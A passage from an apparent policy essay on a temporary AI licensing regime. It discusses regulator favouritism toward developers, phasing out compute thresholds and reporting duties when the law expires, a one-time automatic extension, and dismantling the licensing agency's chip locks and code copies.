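Favouritism is harder to detect, because the companies that benefit won't complain. If the agency licensed only two friendly developers for ten years, they would control the most capable AI in the world and have the most persuasive systems available when the law came up for renewal. The legislatures could require the agency to judge every applicant by the same published tests. They could also let rival companies challenge a licence as well as a refusal, though such challenges would delay some safe models.

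#### Expiry

The day the law expires could be especially dangerous. If 12 companies had stockpiled chips and all started enormous training runs at once, each with an independent 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 6%. It would be safer to raise the threshold in steps, perhaps tenfold every six months, and to lift the duty to report large runs last. Then if one run went badly, the other companies would still have time to stop theirs.

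Legislatures might also let the law lapse by accident while arguing about something else. The law could allow one automatic six-month extension, which nobody could repeat. That would give legislators time to vote and the agency little chance to make extensions routine.

The agency would then have to close. It should remove any remote locks it had on chips and destroy its copies of companies' code. Otherwise the next government would inherit the means of controlling AI without the courts and deadlines that had made them tolerable. But if a new danger appeared the following year, the countries would have to build the system again. They could do this faster if they kept the published tests and a list of trained inspectors, neither of which would let anyone shut down a computer.
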